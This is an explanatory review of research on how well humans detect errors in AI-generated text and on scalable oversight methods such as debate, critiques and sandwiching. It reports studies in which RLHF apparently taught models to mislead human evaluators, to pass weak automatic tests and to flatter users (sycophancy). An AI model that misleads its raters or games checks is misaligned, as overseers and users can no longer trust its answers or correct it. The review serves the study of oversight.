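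Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, introduced Scarecrow, a scheme that gives crowdworkers ten categories of problem to look for, such as repetition, self-contradiction and bad arithmetic. They paid each worker US$40 to take a training course with a test, and admitted those who scored at least 90 out of 100. About 1,300 news-style paragraphs then each went to ten workers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written them. For every problem they found, the workers marked the words, chose a category, rated the severity and explained what was wrong.

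Together the annotators marked more than 41,000 passages. They found more incoherence and more errors of fact and common sense in GPT-3's text than in human text, although Clark's workers could not tell the two apart. The annotators found this difference when GPT-3 ran on the same settings as the other models, but with settings that discouraged it from repeating words, its text had as few apparent errors as the human paragraphs.

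Individually, the workers missed most of what the others found. Dou and colleagues had no expert answer key, so they compared each worker with the other nine:

| Type of error | Share of the words marked by the other nine that one worker also marked | Share of one worker's marked words that any of the other nine had marked |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 35% | 88% |
| Bad arithmetic | 14% | 72% |
| Self-contradiction | 9% | 51% |
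| Facts one could look up in an encyclopedia | 3% | 22% |

Ten readers would catch a contradiction 61% of the time if each had an independent 9% chance of noticing it, but only 26% of the time if each had a 3% chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, can be high even when each reader notices few errors. It was 0.98 for encyclopedic facts because the workers agreed in leaving nearly all the words unmarked. Of the words that at least one worker marked as a factual error, a second worker also marked only 12%.

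Scarecrow also leaves out many of the errors that matter most to a supervisor. Workers labelled a claim "Needs Google" if they would have to search to check it, and were told not to look it up. The study shows that enough trained laypeople can together find contradictions and nonsense in fluent text, but it did not test whether they can find a plausible false claim.

A detailed marking scheme isn't enough if the workers are careless. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), workers checked short highlights against the longer source description. Only 24% passed an attention check that contained an obvious invention. Many marked too much, and when in-house experts reviewed a sample, they found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. Dou's training and entrance test probably contributed a lot to his workers' results.

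### Laypeople and experts in medicine and law

Specialist advice often fails to meet Snow's conditions, because the reader may lack the knowledge to check it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from a health website, with doctors' replies, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers classed 44% of the answers as low in accuracy. Laypeople who did not know the source rated a sample of these low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' replies, and said they would be likely to follow the advice.

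This finding is weaker than it seems. An answer counted as low in accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. Laypeople did rate the model's more accurate answers higher than the doctors' replies. They also found the model's answers easier to understand at both levels of accuracy, so they may have been rewarding clear writing.

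Russell's best readers had spent a lot of time with models, which seems to have helped them recognise generated text. But familiarity may make people worse at noticing wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to look for information. When its first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more or knew them better were less likely to end up with the correct answer. Trust helped when the first answer was right, which suggests that some people accepted the chatbot's answer either way.

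One might expect medical experts to do much better, but a recent comparison found the reverse. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), six AI researchers, six students and eight medical experts marked errors in answers to hypothetical patients' questions. The guidelines expected them to search the internet where necessary. Medical experts also adjudicated the marks, which gave the study its standard of truth:

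| Who marked the errors | Share of errors found | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 90% |
| Students | 22% | 89% |
| Medical experts | 12% | 80% |

When fact-checkers decided what counted as an error, the AI researchers still found the largest share of errors and the medical experts the smallest, so this ranking does not depend on the medical adjudicators' views. The medical experts' marks were still the least often correct (65%), but the students (80%) now did better than the AI researchers (75%). The groups were small and may have differed in motivation, time and practice with the task, so the result doesn't show that medical knowledge is useless. But even the best group missed more than 60% of the errors, and hiring people with relevant degrees did not ensure that they read closely.

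*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models' draft judgments looked formally correct and well written, and at first even the expert jury thought them legally sound. On closer examination, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions because it had cited statutes that do not exist or applied real ones where they were irrelevant. The jury needed both the expertise to recognise these mistakes and a reason to check each citation.

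### Showing people a critique

Checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching a whole text for faults, so a list of possible errors might help reviewers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to write such complaints, called critiques. Reviewers read summaries that answered a question about a longer text, such as "Summarize the story's setting", and wrote down every flaw they could find. They had no time limit and could consult the text, which was roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. For half of the reviews, the model supplied up to eight critiques, which the reviewer could accept, edit or ignore.

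Some summaries came from the model, some from people trying to write good ones, and some from people who had deliberately included a flaw that would be hard to spot. In this last group, the researchers knew what reviewers should find. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques.

To check whether reviewers were accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge each complaint. They considered 73% of the complaints valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when reviewers had the model's help, so the extra complaints were about as good as the rest. With help, reviewers also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

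The model had learned to write critiques from people in the same pool as the reviewers, so it was probably pointing out flaws the reviewers could have recognised themselves. If so, the problem was mainly one of attention. Even with help, reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The researchers also found signs that a model can sometimes identify a poor answer without stating what is wrong with it.

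Later work at OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version trained to write critiques. The researchers had also made the test harder for the models by asking the people inserting bugs to choose ones that a model critic sometimes missed.

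McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. The next most important reason was gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of a particular code library, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. Even experienced programmers can therefore be non-expert evaluators if the code uses a library they don't know.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critiques often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. Their reviews covered more of the real problems than unaided contractors' reviews did, and contained fewer invented ones than the model's. They caught about as many bugs as the model alone, so they contributed mostly by removing false reports.

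Language models can also help find errors that human annotators missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined a collection of summaries that earlier annotators had checked against their sources. Reviewing possible errors proposed by a language model raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources, 128 contained errors. Studies that treat human labels as the truth may therefore overstate the share of errors their readers catch, because they leave out the errors that everyone missed.

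The reviewers in Saunders's study could check a complaint against the text. This is harder when the evidence is elsewhere and the reader doesn't know the field. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people research GPT-4's answers online and gave some participants the model's own guidance on how to check its claims. After their research, participants with and without this guidance were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

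## Why would these failures matter for supervising AI, and did they prompt the research?

Someone who misses an error in a chatbot's answer may follow bad advice once. If a rater misses the same error while comparing answers for RLHF, the rating becomes part of the model's training, and the model may learn to make that kind of error more often.

AI safety researchers argue that these failures affect training, because models are trained on people's judgments. When people cannot tell a true answer from a merely convincing one, training rewards the convincing one. The researchers add that models get better at convincing people as they improve, so supervisors catch a smaller share of their mistakes. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that if raters do not check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good but have systematic flaws that exploit human biases. Michael, Mahdi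 and colleagues wrote in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that raters who cannot separate true answers from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

The argument is plausible, but each part of it needs its own evidence, and some of that evidence is weaker than it first seemed.

### From judgments to rewards

Developers want correct answers, but the signal they can collect is people's approval, and RLHF maximises a reward model's prediction of that approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats correctness, approval and predicted approval as three separate rewards. A higher score from the reward model means more correct answers only as long as predicted approval tracks actual approval and actual approval tracks correctness.

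Some training doesn't depend on people's judgment, because a program can check a sum or run code against tests, and developers can reward correct results directly. But an automatic check can be as superficial as a hurried person's. For programming tasks, Wen's team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their human evaluators worked similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. No program can settle whether medical advice or a summary of a long report is right, so developers still need human judgment for those tasks.

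### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

RLHF can tolerate many careless ratings if the mistakes are random, because a majority vote corrects independent mistakes but makes shared ones worse. Suppose five people independently judge which of two answers is true, and each is right 60% of the time. Exactly three are right in 34.6% of cases, four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time.

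If a persuasive false answer cuts each person's chance of being right from 60% to 40%, the majority of five independent judges is right only about 32% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time on the ordinary question but only about 2% of the time on the misleading one.

Average accuracy can hide this. If one question in five is misleading, going from one judge to 101 raises average accuracy from 56% to about 79%. A developer who looked only at that average would think the extra judges had helped, even though the group would now get nearly every misleading question wrong.

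In standard RLHF, the reward model learns which answer most raters prefer. If 60% prefer the true answer, the model learns to score it about 0.4 points above the false one, and training favours the truth even though 40% of raters chose wrongly. If only 40% prefer the true answer, the false one gets the same lead, and training favours it instead. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of this lead more precise but does not reverse it. Saunders and colleagues had the same concern about their own ratings of summaries, which they thought would be especially unreliable if people overlooked flaws systematically instead of independently.

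An experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how much people's mistakes can overlap. Two groups of four people each answered a set of 100 four-option questions without help, and the researchers combined each group's answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers. For comparison, the middle column below shows the calculated accuracy of a simple vote of four if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options.

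| Questions | One person, on average | Simple vote of four, if mistakes were independent | Actual weighted vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.2% | 74% | 66.0% |
| QuALITY (long stories, five minutes) | 48.6% | 62% | 50.0% |

Voting helped on the exam questions, though less than it would have if the mistakes had been independent, and it hardly helped on the stories. Some questions were probably hard for everybody, and people who skim the same story are likely to miss the same passages. With 100 questions in each set, a few points could be luck, but the shortfall on the stories is 12 points.

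Researchers can also build shared mistakes into an experiment. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues wanted wrong answers that someone could defend convincingly. They used a wrong option only if at least three of five hurried readers chose it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole story picked it as the most tempting wrong answer. Where hurried readers agreed on the wrong option, adding more hurried readers would not correct the mistake.

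### Does training reward the merely convincing?

Some evidence comes from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023; summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026) examined human preferences that Anthropic had collected. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy predicted preferences sometimes made it more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered people excessively.

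This shows that training can favour pleasing answers over true ones, but not that raters couldn't tell the two apart, since people can recognise flattery and still enjoy it. A better test would use evaluators who are trying to find the truth and compare their accuracy before and after a model's training.

Wen and colleagues ran such a test with two small open models. One answered questions about QuALITY stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the story in front of them. The other wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell the participants whether an answer came from the model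 before or after RLHF.

For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
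|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but those answers were hardly more often correct. In one of the story experiments, the evaluators did worse than a coin flip. They had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

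Major bugs might account for much of this result, which seemed to show that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reached that conclusion in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after later examining the code. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of its usual length, so the model's input often lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only by how good it sounded.

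Chandna's team reran one of the story experiments with the full text available to both models, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They had also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't explain the whole difference. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, which had a milder form of the same flaw because the software had shortened about 30% of the problem descriptions.

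Hiding the story from the reward model is defensible, because a person with three minutes cannot check a long text either, but hiding most of it from the model that has to answer is harder to justify. The worry about capable AI is that it will know more than its supervisors, whereas this model often saw too little of the story to answer and could raise its score only by arguing better. A model that can answer correctly can also raise its score by doing so, provided that people find true answers at least somewhat easier to believe than false ones. The story experiments are therefore good evidence of what happens when neither the reward nor the model has access to the truth, but weak evidence of what RLHF does by default.

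### Do better models mislead people more?

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise. This could mean that the flaws were better hidden or that there were fewer of them.

Comparing more and less skilled persuaders on the same kind of false claim would provide stronger evidence. Michael and colleagues had judges who had not read a story question either a skilled human debater or GPT-4, which had access to the story and might be defending a wrong answer. When defending wrong answers, the human debaters fooled the judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. A model that argued as well as those debaters would presumably fool more people than GPT-4 did. However, part of the difference may have come from GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest, which could have made it worse at defending wrong answers regardless of how well it could argue.

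Even if people accept a larger share of a better model's errors, they may accept fewer errors in total. Suppose one model answers 40 out of 100 questions wrong and raters accept half of those answers, so they approve 20 errors. A better model answers only 10 wrong, but is so persuasive that raters accept 80% of them, or 8 errors. Users are better off with the second model most of the time. But its supervisors can no longer rely on their own checks to find the remaining errors, and the lower total matters less if those errors are serious.

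Better models can also help the people who supervise them. In the same work on critiques, larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. If that continues, supervisors with an AI assistant might keep up with improving models. But on summaries, the researchers found no sign that larger models were closing the gap between recognising a poor summary and explaining what was wrong with it.

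Assistance also works only if checking the help is easier than checking the original answer. Saunders and colleagues describe a case where it may not be easier. A person judging a plan for solving climate change may need answers to complex economic questions, and judging those answers may require predictions about the effects of climate change. So whether supervisors fall further behind depends on the task and on the help they get.

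### Which failures resemble supervising a more capable model?

Many of the failures in studies of crowdworkers had ordinary causes, such as rushed reading, undefined questions or having no better text to compare against. Better pay, more time and clearer instructions would fix much of this. But someone who supervises a more capable model may lack knowledge that care and good instructions can't supply.

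Clark's result matters for supervision mainly because so many workers relied on grammar and style, which are also weak evidence of whether an answer is true.

The reviewers of misleading summaries are a closer match to the problem of supervising AI, because they had time to look but still missed most of the planted flaws. But Saunders and colleagues point out that the task was not very hard for people, who needed up to about ten minutes to do it. Critiques might help less when the reviewer could not have understood the flaw.

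The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were more like future supervisors of AI, because they had to rely on someone who knew more than they did and might be lying. When they questioned a single human debater and reached the wrong verdict, 52% of the errors came from failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest debater, and only 20% came from overlooking a clear argument by an honest one. More attentive judges would have avoided some of these mistakes, but probably not most.

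Haste is harder to classify. A crowdworker who rushes to earn more could slow down, but a person who must approve thousands of pages of a model's work cannot read them all. For that person, having too little time has much the same effect as having no access to the source. An experiment with hurried readers can therefore simulate supervision if the time limit keeps them from seeing the evidence, but not if they didn't bother to look.

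In most of the earlier studies, the model had also not been trained on its evaluators' judgments. GPT-3 had not been trained on the verdicts of Clark's readers, so any passage that fooled them did so by accident. RLHF moves a model's answers towards whatever raters approve of, including the kinds of error they tend to overlook. Error rates measured before such training may therefore understate how often the same raters misjudge the model's answers afterwards. This is a good reason to compare evaluators' accuracy before and after the model is trained, despite the faults in the first attempt to do so.

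### What prompted the oversight experiments?

The dates and reference lists suggest that the studies of crowdworkers did not lead to the first oversight experiments with QuALITY, even though the studies came first. Clark published her paper in July 2021 and Karpinska hers in September, and the experiments followed in 2022.

The problem of scalable oversight is older than either study of crowdworkers. Bowman and colleagues trace it to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, before OpenAI had released GPT-2. By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had reported debates between people over counterintuitive physics questions. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in March 2021, four months before Clark's paper. The two studies cannot have inspired any of this work, but they could have influenced later experiments.

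Irving and Askell had also raised the problem of human error by 2019, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Michael and colleagues draw two recommendations from that paper. The first is that debates should use hard questions with a known true answer and plausible false ones, where the complete argument for the truth is too long to fit into the debate. The second is that researchers should also test judges on questions that exploit cognitive or social biases, or on which people start with strong but mistaken beliefs. Michael and colleagues followed the first recommendation in their experiment but left the second for later, since their judges began with no strong opinion about the stories.

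The reference lists contain little evidence that Clark or Karpinska influenced the later work. Parrish and colleagues cite neither, and nor does their second study of debate, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Both papers start from a different observation, that models give believable but false answers. They cite the 2018 debate proposal and WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with the help of a web browser. Saunders and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues also cite neither Clark nor Karpinska, and nor does the main text of Bowman and colleagues.

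These researchers did cite evidence that people misjudge AI, but much of it came from studies of people making decisions with an AI's help. The two Parrish papers and Bowman and colleagues all cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that when a person and a model are about equally good at a task, the model's explanations do not make the person significantly more accurate. Bowman and colleagues summarize the risk as simple explanations tending to make people trust the AI more than they should. Bansal's study bears more directly on supervision than Clark's does, because its participants had to decide whether to accept an AI's answer that might be wrong.

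The connection through people and methods is much stronger. Parrish, Nangia and Bowman helped create QuALITY, a reading test from natural language processing, and then used it in both debate studies. Bowman also led the first sandwiching experiment and co-authored the papers by Michael and Wen. Nobody from Clark's or Karpinska's team worked on any of these experiments.

Parrish and colleagues took the usual precautions against careless work. For their first study, they recruited 194 judges on Mechanical Turk. They paid 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer, to discourage guessing, and included test questions to check that people were paying attention. For the two-turn study, they hired 32 judges on Upwork and kept the 16 who did best in a trial. Karpinska had also found some of her teachers on Upwork. Both groups faced the same practical problem and could have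 arrived at similar solutions without reading each other's work.

A few direct citations connect the oversight experiments to research on how people judge generated text. Saunders and colleagues mentioned a 2019 tool by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, which helps readers recognise machine writing, as an example of software that assists human judgment. They also called for concrete examples of biased human supervision leading to models that mislead their supervisors, because concerns about this were still very abstract. Two years later, Wen and colleagues set out to provide one. To explain why human ratings are unreliable, they cited the Saunders team's findings on missed flaws and Hosking's evidence that raters overlook errors in assertive text.

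## Why do oversight experiments use readers who lack time to read?

Oversight experiments need questions that judges can't answer alone but that somebody can. These are hard to find, because ordinary judges can usually answer a question if its answer is easy to establish, and otherwise the researcher has to pay experts and may still be unsure. Long documents are a cheaper source of suitable questions. Someone who reads a whole story can usually answer questions about it, but often can't with only 90 seconds or a few quotations.

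### Choosing a task

A sandwiching experiment needs a model that can do better than its supervisors and a task on which simple methods, such as training the model on the supervisors' ratings, leave room for improvement. Ideally, these methods fall short because they don't make full use of the model's ability, so a larger model trained the same way would do no better. If they fall short only because the model is weak, researchers learn little about supervision from the experiment. They also need a better method to try, preferably a simple one.

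Researchers can put judges at a disadvantage by recruiting people who lack specialist knowledge of, say, medicine or physics. This resembles a future in which models have knowledge and concepts that people don't. But when researchers began planning sandwiching experiments in 2021, they had trouble finding a model that knew enough about such subjects. The alternative was to limit how long or how much the judges could read. The model then has an advantage simply because it has read more. That is a less close match to a superhuman model, but it lets researchers run the experiment with a weaker one.

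Suppose a model reads a whole document, but each person rating its answers sees only a snippet of about 200 tokens. People who read the whole document can supply the right answers. But if one snippet is enough to answer a question, supervision is too easy, and if the answer depends on several snippets, a weak model may fail too. A snippet can also mislead out of context. The ideal questions would require a broad understanding of the text but have answers that careful readers agree on.

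### How Pang's team built QuALITY

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) produced questions of this kind for a different purpose in *QuALITY*. They wanted to test whether newer language models could understand a long text, at a time when most of the best models could process only a few hundred words. They collected 381 texts averaging 5,159 tokens. Of these, 285 were stories, mostly science fiction, from the online library Project Gutenberg, and most of the others were articles from *Slate* magazine.

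The team hired 22 writers on Upwork, most of whom had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text and then wrote ten four-option questions about it. Two writers worked on every text.

Five workers from Mechanical Turk then tried to answer each question. Each worker read the question and the options, then pressed a button to reveal the text for 40 seconds. The worker could skim the text or search it for a word before it disappeared, and then had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 2% to 4% of a story in 40 seconds.

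Other workers had no time limit, and spent nearly an hour on each text and its 20 questions. Three or five of them answered each question. They also reported whether it had a single clear answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was most tempting. The researchers treated the majority answer as correct, counting the question writer's answer as one vote. They dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

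On each of 3,360 of these questions, half of the set, most of the hurried workers answered wrong. The researchers called this half QuALITY-HARD. Writers earned a bonus for questions that patient readers got right and hurried readers got wrong. Researchers often collect difficult questions by keeping those that a model gets wrong, but models did so badly on long texts that their mistakes would have given the writers little guidance. Writers could more easily imagine what another person would get wrong.

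To estimate human accuracy, the team had three new readers answer each of 367 questions. Their majority answer matched the official one on 93.5% of the questions, including 89.1% of the HARD ones and 97.0% of the rest. A single careful reader would probably score lower. Careful readers had also chosen the official answers by vote, so these figures measure agreement among such readers.

Some questions probably entered the HARD subset by luck. If each hurried worker had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, most of the five would be wrong on half the questions, almost exactly the share that became HARD. But luck can't explain why patient readers and software also did worse on HARD questions, so those questions must be harder in some way that extra time doesn't fully remove. They don't depend on much more of the text, since patient readers said that 26% of them needed at least a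 third of it, compared with 22% of the other questions.

### From a reading test to a test of supervision

Pang's team used the 40-second limit to find difficult questions. Oversight researchers later reused the questions but set their own limits so that judges would need help. The first experiments gave judges more than 40 seconds with the text, and some later ones withheld it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), for example, models with access to the story argued about it, and judges saw only the models' arguments and the passages they quoted.

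The last column below estimates how much of a story a judge could read. For the timed studies, it assumes judges read at an ordinary speed and spent all their time on the story, so the true share was probably smaller.

| Study | What judges could consult | Limit | Share of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round of arguments | The whole story | 90 seconds, plus 30 to finalise an answer | 5–10% |
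| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The whole story | 5 minutes per judgment | 17–33% |
| Bowman and colleagues | The whole story | 5 minutes per question | 17–33% |
| Wen and colleagues | The whole story | 3 minutes | 10–20% |
| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | No clock, but a small scoring penalty for each extra round | 3.5% on average in debates between people |
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | Three rounds, up to 900 words in total | Only what the models quoted |

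The researchers mostly chose these limits for practical reasons. For their two-round study, Parrish and colleagues timed the better judges in a pilot. A quarter of the responses took more than 101 seconds with the first arguments, and a quarter took more than 195 seconds with the story. The team added these figures to set a limit of roughly five minutes, so that judges would have enough time even on longer questions.

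In the pilot for their one-round study, the team tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found virtually no difference in accuracy. In the main experiment, most judges answered before their 90 seconds ran out, and judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. Perhaps they found what they could by searching and then stopped, since one more minute helps little with a story that takes 15 minutes to read. The researchers admitted that the time limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked.

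A time limit also leaves some readers knowing more than others. One of Bowman's five QuALITY participants scored 89% in five minutes without help, while the other four averaged 49%. The team could not fully rule out cheating but thought this person was unusually good at speed-reading. They excluded the person from the results because a sandwiching experiment assumes that participants lack something the model can provide. They also excluded a participant who scored 84% on the exam questions in MMLU, and acknowledged that removing the strongest people made it harder to notice when the model's help was useless.

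Hiding the text prevents fast readers from catching up. Michael's team used only fiction so that judges could almost never work out an answer from what they already knew. In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%. The team penalised extra rounds because debaters who kept quoting would eventually reveal the whole story. Khan's team also tested judges with only the question and two options. People scored 60% and models 48%, so people had some success at guessing the right option.

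Khan and colleagues also preferred long stories because they contain many passages a debater can quote in support of a wrong answer. On MMLU, the models often struggled to argue persuasively for a wrong answer and conceded or admitted the errors in their own argument. A judge could then pick the right answer without learning anything about how to handle a skilled liar.

### What hurried readers can still do

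In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected that hiding a text limits judges artificially, because superhuman AI will probably also surpass people in other ways, such as mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a quoted line in which a character admits to a lie, and see why it matters, but a judge who doesn't know the mathematics may be no better off when a debater quotes a line from a proof.

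Many QuALITY questions require some interpretation. Pang's team sorted 500 of them by hand and found that 28% involved symbolism or a reader's interpretation. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the text was right only 26.6% of the time. But educated adults can interpret a science fiction story about as well as the debaters can, so this kind of experiment tests whether judges get the right evidence from someone who has it. It is a much weaker test of whether judges could follow evidence they couldn't interpret on their own.

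Kenton's team compared tasks in which the judges, who were also models, could not see a source text with tasks in which they had the same information as the debaters. The judges did better with debate than answering alone when the text was hidden, but debate helped only a little or not at all when they had the same information.

Another weakness is that all the judges' evidence comes from one text. In the experiments by Michael and Khan, software confirmed that quotations appeared in the story, so judges had a few reliable facts. Someone supervising an AI's medical or economic advice may have to weigh many sources that disagree, and checking that a quotation is genuine won't show whether its source is right. Michael's team made their task somewhat more realistic by excluding questions that patient readers thought a sentence or two could settle. They did not claim that their result would carry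 over to questions that draw on much more knowledge.

Even when questions are about a single story, the correct answer isn't always certain. Michael's team used only questions on which every patient reader had agreed, and after each debate asked the debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters considered it completely ambiguous 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. The team estimated from this that even a fully informed judge would match the official answers only about 92.5% of the time.

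Models may also have seen the stories in training, since Project Gutenberg's texts are free online. Michael's team thought GPT-4 probably had. This isn't a problem when GPT-4 is a debater, because debaters are given the story anyway. But a model acting as the judge, who isn't supposed to know the story, might recall the plot.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, QuALITY questions that named the text and its author but did not include the text. It answered 39.5% correctly, where random guessing would give 25%. Some of that difference could come from memory, and some from clues in the wording of the questions and options. Software that Pang's team had trained on reading-comprehension questions scored 43.3% on QuALITY from that wording alone. Yang's team then trained Llama on a large body of generated text about the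 stories, and its score rose to 56.2%. A developer who trains a model on enough discussion of the stories could therefore accidentally make it unsuitable as a judge that is meant to be unfamiliar with them. Khan's check found no sign that the model judges had learned the stories, since they scored 48% with two options, where guessing would give 50%, but newer models would need the same check.

### Questions that more time doesn't answer

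Rein, who worked on the debates with Michael, led a team that took the other approach and wrote questions requiring specialist knowledge. They published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not give away the answer. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question and got 34% right. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

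Most people can read a QuALITY story in half an hour, but non-experts who spent that long on a GPQA question scored only nine percentage points above guessing. Their disadvantage is much more like that of someone supervising an AI that knows more than they do. However, experts disagree with GPQA's official answers a quarter to a third of the time, so when a judge disagrees with one, a researcher can't always tell which is wrong.

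Researchers can reduce this problem with GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Rein's team selected these questions much as Pang's team had selected QuALITY-HARD, a set of questions that patient readers generally answered correctly and hurried readers generally got wrong.

GPQA was not much use for debate at first. When Khan's team tried it with GPT-4, the model got less than 40% of the questions right, and the team had the impression that the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively. Kenton's team used the questions in two ways. In one, only the debaters received an article that explained the answer, as in a QuALITY debate. In the other, nobody had the article, so any advantage the debaters had over the judge had to come from what they already knew or could work out.

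In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. This let them find judges who lacked knowledge without hiding a text or writing exam questions. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of specific claims, one true and one false. Their human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The researchers recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate to separate what the judge already knew from what the debate changed.

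### When models can answer the questions

In 2021, the best software Pang's team tried scored 55.4% on QuALITY. By 2024, a model in Khan's experiments that could read the whole story scored 92.5% on HARD questions with two options. The human score of 89.1% isn't directly comparable, because people had four options, but 92.5% leaves little room for improvement. Scores on GPQA have also risen. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond subset when the questions came out. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists three models at about 95%, led by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The company no longer runs the test on new models.

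Scores this high make GPQA Diamond nearly useless for comparing the best models and much less useful for sandwiching, because the model no longer falls between the non-experts and a reliable standard. A judge who simply accepted the model's answers would be right about 95% of the time, which leaves a better method of supervision little room to improve accuracy.

Debate is different because the researcher assigns one model to argue for the wrong answer. Stronger models should do this better, provided they don't refuse, since they have the knowledge that Khan's GPT-4 debaters lacked. GPQA may therefore be a better source of debates for human judges now than it was in 2023, but researchers would have to stop the judges from looking anything up. Rein's non-experts failed even with full access to the web, whereas anyone with web access today can probably get the right answer from a chatbot.

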